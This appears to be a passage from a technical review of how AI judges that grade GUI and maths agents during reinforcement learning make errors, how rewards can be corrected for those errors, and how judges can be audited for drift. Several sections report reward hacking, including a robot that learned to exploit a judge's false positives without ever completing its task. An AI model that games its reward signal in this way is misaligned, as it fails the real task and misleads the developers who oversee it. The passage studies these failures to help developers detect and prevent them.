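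OS-Themis had a similar problem on web tasks. Li and colleagues tested it on trajectories from the benchmark by Lù and colleagues, where its highest recall was 54.4%, with 76.1% precision. A plain GPT-4o judge had 80.3% recall and 68.1% precision. Based on these figures, J is about 0.48 for OS-Themis and 0.67 for GPT-4o, so OS-Themis's higher precision did not make up for its lower recall.

Li and colleagues give two explanations for the low recall. The more convincing one is that many of the successful trajectories came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and contain only actions, without written reasoning. OS-Themis was not designed for such trajectories, so it may have rejected good work because the agent didn't explain it. The other explanation, that the benchmark has far more failures than successes, can't be right, because recall depends only on the successes. Li and colleagues also warn that vision-language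 judges could systematically penalise legitimate ways of using accessibility-oriented interfaces or non-standard layouts.

Systematic false negatives like these do two kinds of damage. First, they discourage valid methods. Suppose an agent can save a file through a menu or with a keyboard shortcut, and the judge accepts 90% of menu successes but only 30% of shortcut successes. In a group with at least one reward, every rejected success gets a negative advantage, so the agent gradually abandons the shortcut even if it is more reliable.

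The second is that hard tasks produce even fewer rewards. If the agent completes a task in 2% of attempts, a perfect judge would find at least one success in about 15% of groups of eight attempts. If the task calls for an unusual solution and the judge accepts only 30% of its successes, about 5% of groups would contain a reward. The chance that an attempt earns a reward is the success rate times the judge's recall on that task, so low recall is most likely to remove the signal from the tasks where the agent most needs it.

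*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in mathematics. Two language models regraded about 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong, and both models judged 38.5% of the answers to be right. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on only one. Most of the checker's mistakes were on answers that contained ordinary words or wrote the same result with different formatting or notation.

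They then trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems using GRPO with groups of eight answers. Early in training, the checker found no right answer in 50% of the groups, while the language models found none in 35%. So in three out of ten groups that the checker scored as all wrong, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once but got no reward. The gap narrowed later in training.

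To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues added TinyV, a small language model that re-examines answers the checker rejected. Models trained this way learned faster and scored up to 10% higher on maths tests. The original checker's errors were mostly false negatives, so giving answers a second chance carried little risk. With a lenient GUI judge, the same change could add more false positives than it removes false negatives.

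Their results also show that models did poorly on hard-to-check questions when those questions were left out of training to avoid the problem. Similarly, if a judge almost never rewards tasks whose results rarely appear on the screen, a GUI agent might do badly on those tasks.

An agent can sometimes adapt to a systematic false negative. Egashira and colleagues' models, for example, stopped using an answer format that the checker rejected. A GUI agent could likewise learn to write out its reasoning or stay on the screen that shows the result.

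### More evidence can raise both precision and recall

If a judge sees only screenshots and can't confirm that an attempt succeeded, accepting the attempt risks a false positive and rejecting it risks a false negative. Two of the judges from the earlier training comparison check the device directly, which can show whether the attempt succeeded.

VAGEN, by Cui and colleagues, starts with the evidence that is easiest to get, which is the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain false claims. If this isn't enough, VAGEN looks up earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the computer only if it still can't reach a verdict. For example, it can open a shop's order page to check whether an agent bought a certain book.

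The researchers used human labels to compare judges on desktop attempts by a strong agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a weak one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Each cell shows precision, then recall.

| Judge | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only | 85.7%, 72.8% | 68.4%, 52.9% |
| Screenshots of up to 15 steps | 87.1%, 88.2% | 76.6%, 79.4% |
| PRORE | 90.0%, 90.8% | 80.2%, 81.7% |
| VAGEN | 94.0%, 95.2% | 88.5%, 90.1% |

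Both measures rise at each step down the table. The judges given less evidence missed more of the weak agent's successes than of the strong agent's. The judge given only the final screenshot recognised barely half of the weak agent's successes.

Much of VAGEN's advantage comes from interacting with the computer. Without the tools to do this, its accuracy on the weak agent's attempts, measured against the benchmark's scripts, fell from 85.0% to 79.2%, about the same as the judge given up to 15 screenshots. Accuracy fell more when VAGEN couldn't operate the interface (to 80.9%) than when it couldn't run commands (to 84.5%).

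In PRORE, by Dai and colleagues, a general-purpose model decides what to check, and a phone agent then opens the relevant app and checks it. In one example, the task was to move a note to another folder. The agent moved it and then returned to the original folder. A file there with a similar name misled a judge that saw only the screenshots, and the judge rejected the attempt. PRORE's phone agent found the note in the destination folder in five steps, compared with eleven for the original task.

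Extra evidence helps only if the judge uses it well. Dai and colleagues added PRORE's parts one at a time. The precision and recall in this table are calculated from their published counts, which are consistent with a sample of about 116 attempts.

| Version of PRORE | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on the phone | 86% | 94% |
| Simple checks | 95% | 85% |
| Checks planned by the general-purpose model | 96% | 87% |
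| Also compares the agent's claims with what the checks found | 94% | 94% |
| Also repeats the checks, refining them each time | 95% | 95% |

The simple checks made the judge stricter, cutting false positives from about nine to three but raising false negatives from about four to nine. A likely reason for the extra false negatives is that the phone agent sometimes fails to find the evidence. It completed only two thirds of such checks on AndroidWorld, and a note it can't find looks the same as a note that was never moved. Comparing the claims from both sources restored recall. The differences are only a few attempts each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

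Interactive judges have practical drawbacks. PRORE costs about $0.06 per attempt, or roughly $3,100 for the 51,200 verdicts that Sun and colleagues estimate a modest training run needs. The device must stay in its final state until the judge has finished, and the judge must not change what it is checking. If only a recorded trajectory remains, neither system has a device to probe.

When no device is available, a developer can train the judge to assess recordings more accurately. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained ExeVRM, a judge that watches an attempt as a video with one frame per step and never sees the agent's text. Training raised precision from 77.6% to 82.9% and recall from 49.9% to 87.7% on the same videos.

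The higher precision is misleading, because the false-positive rate calculated from these figures also rose, from about 14% to 18%. Precision improved only because the judge accepted so many more successes. The benchmark is also partly artificial, since many of its failures are successful recordings paired with the wrong instruction. On the benchmark's real agent attempts, which cover just ten tasks, training raised recall from 65% to 78% and lowered the false-positive rate from about 22% to 13%.

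Song and colleagues also raised the judge's recall from 80.5% to 87.7%, with almost no change in precision, by increasing the image resolution from 360p to 720p. At 360p, the judge may have been unable to read small text that it needed to confirm some successes.

### When should recall come first?

Recall matters more than precision when the agent usually succeeds, as the break-even figures above show. It also matters more when a judge rejects nearly every attempt at a particular kind of task. Making the judge stricter can't help with those tasks, because there are hardly any false rewards to remove. Accepting even a few of the successes it now rejects would give the agent something to learn from.

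This problem is harder to notice than false positives. A developer can estimate precision by checking a sample of accepted attempts, but the missed successes are among the rejected ones. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and the judge has 50% recall and no false positives, only about one in 19 rejected attempts is a success. Checking 100 of them would turn up about five, too few for a good estimate of recall.

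It is more efficient to look at tasks where the judge rewards no attempts. With the same agent and judge, about 35% of unrewarded groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. The developer could send the unrewarded groups to a second judge, much as Xu and colleagues did with rejected maths answers, but that judge would need a very low false-positive rate. At 5%, it would accept at least one failure in a third of the groups where all eight attempts had failed, and the agent would learn from a false reward where it had previously learned nothing.

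## Can training correct for a judge's known errors?

A developer who has measured a judge's recall and false-positive rate can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. But the adjustment doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, and standard GRPO cancels it.

### A reward that is right on average

Over many successful attempts, a judge's verdicts of 1 or 0 average out to its recall, and over many failed ones to its false-positive rate. Correct rewards would average 1 and 0. Subtracting the false-positive rate from every verdict brings the average for failures down to 0 and leaves successes with recall minus the false-positive rate, which is Youden's index (J). Dividing by J then brings successes up to 1:

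corrected reward = (verdict − false-positive rate) / J

A judge with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate has a J of 0.7, so an accepted attempt gets a reward of 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2 / 0.7, or −0.29. The judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones, so their average rewards are 1 and 0, respectively.

The errors cancel only over many attempts, and no individual attempt gets the right reward. For example, a failure that the judge accepts now gets 1.14, up from 1. The rewards also vary more as J shrinks. The last column shows this variation as the standard deviation of a failed attempt's reward, which would be zero with a perfect judge.

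| Recall | False-positive rate | J | Accepted attempt gets | Rejected attempt gets | Spread for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 1.14 | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.15 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 2.45 |
| 52% | 48% | 0.04 | 13 | −12 | 12.5 |

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought this correction to reinforcement learning from work on mislabelled training data. They proved that Q-learning, a classic algorithm, still finds the best policy with corrected rewards. Their upper bound on the experience needed grows with 1/J², so it is about twice as high at a J of 0.7 as with an error-free judge, and 25 times as high at 0.2.

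They also estimated the error rates without labels, by observing the reward for the same action many times and inferring the true value from those observations. This wouldn't work well for a GUI judge, which tends to repeat its mistakes, because a repeated mistake would look like the true value.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this method the backward correction. They add a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights the update so that, on average, it points in the same direction as an update computed from correct rewards.

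One set of weights with this property uses the false-negative rate for accepted attempts and the false-negative rate minus one for rejected attempts. For the judge with 90% recall, those weights are +0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for successes and 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7 for failures. The agent learns by moving away from failures, and the false-positive rate affects only how strongly it does so. The weights are not divided by J, so they stay between −1 and 1 even for a poor judge. This would help explain why Cai and colleagues found the forward correction more stable when errors were frequent.

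### Corrected rewards on three operating systems

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tested the backward correction on GUI agents. They trained UI-TARS to use macOS, Windows and Linux. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each operating system, or 7,560 in total. They set aside a third, 20 per application, to calibrate the judge. They compared its verdicts on those tasks with correct labels to get separate error rates for each system. The agents trained on the remaining tasks and on tasks from three existing datasets, and received one reward at the end of each attempt.

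The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward the agent will earn. An action gets a positive advantage if the outcome is better than the critic predicted, rather than better than other attempts in a group.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
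| Raw rewards, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected rewards, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw rewards, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

When each system had its own agent, training with corrected rewards produced success rates averaging 12.6 percentage points above no training and 5.1 points above raw rewards. When a single agent handled all systems, the average advantage over raw rewards was only 1.6 points. Corrected rewards did better in all six comparisons, but Sumyk and Kosovan report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and the 1.4-point gap on OSWorld amounts to about five tasks.

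The Linux judge was poor. Its published error table matches 840 attempts, one for each calibration task:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 435 successes | 209 | 226 |
| 405 failures | 103 | 302 |

The judge missed 52% of successes and accepted 25% of failures, so J was only 0.23. A third of the attempts it accepted had failed. Training on its raw rewards still raised the success rate on OSWorld from 28.3% to 41.8%, which is possible in theory when J is positive. Plesner and colleagues found similar tolerance to errors when they deliberately flipped verdicts in single runs on coding tasks. Their best average test score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%.

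Sumyk and Kosovan write in their conclusion that raw rewards slightly degraded performance on OSWorld, but their results table shows gains of 10.2 and 13.5 points over the untrained agent. The four shares in their Windows error table add up to 1.12 instead of 1, and two of them repeat Linux values, so the table can't be used to check the Windows correction.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The correction gives all accepted attempts one reward and all rejected attempts a lower one. With the Linux judge's error rates, these are 3.30 and −1.12 instead of 1 and 0. In a group of four with one accepted attempt, the corrected rewards have a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 1.91. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as with raw rewards.

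El Mansouri and colleagues point out that group normalization cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales the reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The forward weights in the example above would cancel too, because they equal the verdict minus a constant. Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues avoid this by applying their corrections after normalization.

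Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the division by J still takes effect and makes the average update the same as with correct rewards. Multiplying the raw rewards by 1/J would do the same, since the shift cancels. The correction therefore makes updates larger without changing their direction, which matters mainly when something else, such as a KL penalty, also influences the agent.

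To make the correction work in GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues changed the divisor to an estimate of what the standard deviation would be if every reward were correct. They calculate it by subtracting the variation that the judge's errors add. They measured the error rates of the two judges from their earlier maths comparison on about 1,500 labelled answers, then tested the method with those judges and Qwen3-0.6B.

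| Judge | No correction | Correction, usual divisor | Correction, new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama judge | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The first two columns should match because the usual divisor cancels the correction, making the two methods mathematically equivalent. For the Llama judge, they differ by 3.7 points, more than either gain from the new divisor. Variation between runs better explains this gap, though El Mansouri and colleagues take the 72.8% as confirmation that the correction needs both parts.

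The correction looks stronger in El Mansouri and colleagues' Dr. GRPO experiments with deliberately flipped rewards, where it helped in all 16 comparisons. But one result suggests that it does more than remove errors, which could at best make a judge as accurate as a perfect checker. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.8% without the correction and 71.0% with it, but 65.7% when trained with a perfect checker. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but larger rewards or chance could also explain the difference. Training with a perfect checker and rewards multiplied by the same factor as in the correction would help separate these explanations.

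### What could explain a gain under PPO?

Once PPO's critic has learned the average reward, it cancels most of the shift, so mainly the change of scale remains. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that shifting and rescaling rewards makes no difference on average to algorithms of this kind. Their gain would therefore have to come from the details of training or from chance.

On Linux, the correction made the difference in reward between an accepted and a rejected attempt 4.4 times as large. Larger rewards can speed up learning, although many PPO implementations normalize advantages, which would cancel most of this effect. If reward scale caused the gap in results, the agents trained on raw rewards may have learned too slowly, and a higher learning rate might have closed it.

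Negative rewards may also have helped early in training. Before the critic has learned to predict anything, a raw reward of 0 for a rejected attempt has little effect on the agent, while a reward of −1.12 makes the agent less likely to repeat what it just did.

Discounting could have a more lasting effect. Sumyk and Kosovan multiply the final reward by a factor that shrinks with each step of the attempt. A raw reward of 0 stays 0, but a negative reward moves closer to 0 as the attempt gets longer. With a discount of 1% per step, for example, a rejected Linux attempt would get −1.02 after 10 steps and −0.68 after 50. The larger penalty for failing quickly could usefully discourage the agent from stopping before the task is done, but it has nothing to do with the judge's errors.

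The results also give little support to the idea that error correction caused the gain. When a single agent is trained for all systems, the correction gives more weight to systems with weaker judges, because each system has its own error rates. When each system has its own agent, the correction only shifts and scales the reward for every attempt by the same amounts. Yet the gain was larger with separate agents. On Linux, the correction greatly enlarged the rewards but added only 1.4 points.

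A simple control would be to train on raw rewards after applying an arbitrary shift and scale of similar size. If those agents improved as much, the measured error rates would not explain the improvement.

### Some failures can still earn more than successes

The correction uses one false-positive rate for all failures, so it can't compensate for a judge that accepts one kind of failure more often than others. In the earlier text message example, the judge accepts messages sent to a wrong number slightly more often than correct ones. If the developer corrects the rewards with the error rates from the start of training, correct messages earn an average reward of 1.00 and wrong-number messages earn 1.07, so training still favours sending the message to the wrong number.

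In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction against errors that depend on the question. They trained a maths model on data in which half of the answer keys were wrong. The model trained with the correction did about as well as one trained with plain GRPO, and both scored more than three points below a model trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi write that nobody has tested the methods of Cai and colleagues or El Mansouri and colleagues on false positives that a model can learn to exploit.

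### Error rates change during training

A judge's error rates may change during training, so rates measured beforehand may become inaccurate. Rad and colleagues, whose theory uses the rates at each point in training, note that both rates can drift as the agent and the judge change. Sumyk and Kosovan list the same problem as a limitation of their work, because an improving agent visits different screens from the ones used for calibration.

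Precision can hide this drift because it rises with the agent's success rate. A judge with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate has 33% precision when the agent succeeds 10% of the time. Suppose the success rate rises to 50%, but the remaining failures are more convincing, so the false-positive rate doubles to 40%. Precision still rises to 69%. A developer watching only precision would see a large improvement even though the judge had become worse at telling successes from failures.

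Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tracked a judge throughout the training of a small maths model. The judge gave each answer a probability of being right, calibrated beforehand on answers from four other models. Over 100 updates and 25,600 answers, the judge's average reward stayed four to six points below the model's true accuracy, with no sign that the model was learning to fool the judge.

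A second run used only problems that the model usually failed. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the run, but it overestimated how likely answers were to be right, giving an average probability of 28% when only 17% were right. It also accepted only 65% of the right answers. In these short runs, harder tasks worsened the judge's calibration more than training did.

Other judges have been less stable. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it graded became stronger, although this was a comparison between models rather than a training run. In a study of medical answers, the share of newly rewarded criteria that the model had not met grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but there was no such trend with a strong judge.

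Training with a vision-language judge can fail completely. In a robot simulation described in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the judge's rewards for a nut-assembly task rose during training, but the robot never completed it. The robot had learned to exploit the judge's false positives.

There is little evidence on how a judge's error rates change while a GUI agent trains. *LiteGUI* (2026) reports 94.5% recall and 81.2% precision for a judge that grades an agent's planning, but warns that agreement with people on a fixed sample doesn't rule out reward hacking during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) calls a judge's robustness under sustained training an open challenge. It cites WebRL, by Qi and colleagues, which trains its judge on the current agent's attempts so the judge can keep up with new behaviour.

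### Auditing accepted attempts

A developer can check for drift by regularly labelling a random sample of the attempts the judge accepted. The table shows how many labels it takes to estimate precision within a given margin with 95% confidence.

| True precision | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 | 1,067 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 | 384 |

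Detecting a change takes more labels than making a single estimate. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 80% to 70% requires about 290 attempts in each of the two audits. A judge can also make errors that an audit misses. Zhu and Kang calculate that the error rate could still be up to 3% when a check of 100 items finds no errors.

The audit can also reveal a rise in the false-positive rate that precision hides. The training log already records the share of attempts that the judge accepts. With a rough figure for recall, the developer can calculate

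success rate = share accepted × precision / recall

false-positive rate = share accepted × (1 − precision) / (1 − success rate)

In the example where the false-positive rate doubled, the judge accepts 65% of attempts with 69% precision. At 90% recall, the formulas give a 50% success rate and a 40% false-positive rate. If recall were really 80%, they would give a 46% false-positive rate, so the warning doesn't depend on knowing recall exactly.

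The auditor needs better evidence than the judge had. A person who sees only the final screenshot that the judge saw may also miss an unsaved file, so the developer should keep the files and the final state of the device for the sampled attempts.

Using a few correct labels as rewards may not be enough to compensate for a faulty judge. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced their faulty arithmetic checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker every ten updates meant that learning was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing collapse required using it every two updates. Having people label that many GUI attempts would be too expensive, although scripts might be able to check some of the tasks.

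### Correcting by task type

A judge's error rates can differ widely between tasks, so Sumyk and Kosovan suggest measuring them separately for each task family or application type. This takes many more labels. Their 840 Linux attempts put J between 0.16 and 0.29, so the correction should have multiplied the rewards by somewhere between 3.5 and 6.1. With only the 20 attempts for one application, the standard error of J would be about 0.21, almost as large as J itself. Grouping applications that share a weakness, such as results that don't show on the final screen, would give more reliable estimates.

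Using separate rates for each task type would still make no difference in GRPO, because every attempt in a group is at the same task, so they all get the same correction and it cancels. In PPO or Dr. GRPO, the correction could change how much each task type counts, but dividing by a small J would give the most weight to the tasks the judge grades worst. It may be safer to use a different judge for those tasks or leave them out.

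A correction changes which attempts GRPO reinforces only if it distinguishes between attempts at the same task. Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated probabilities do this. Training on them with Dr. GRPO raised the maths model's score from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% it reached with the answer key. Training on an ordinary probability readout from a judge with the same base model and calibration procedure gave 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance.

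A GUI developer could do something similar with audit results. Suppose the audit finds that 90% of accepted attempts that saved the file were real successes, but only 30% of those that didn't save it were. The developer could give the first group a reward of 0.9 and the second 0.3, and GRPO would then favour saving the file. Labelling twenty attempts from each group would be enough to tell rates that far apart, but someone would first have to notice that the success rate differs with whether the file was saved.
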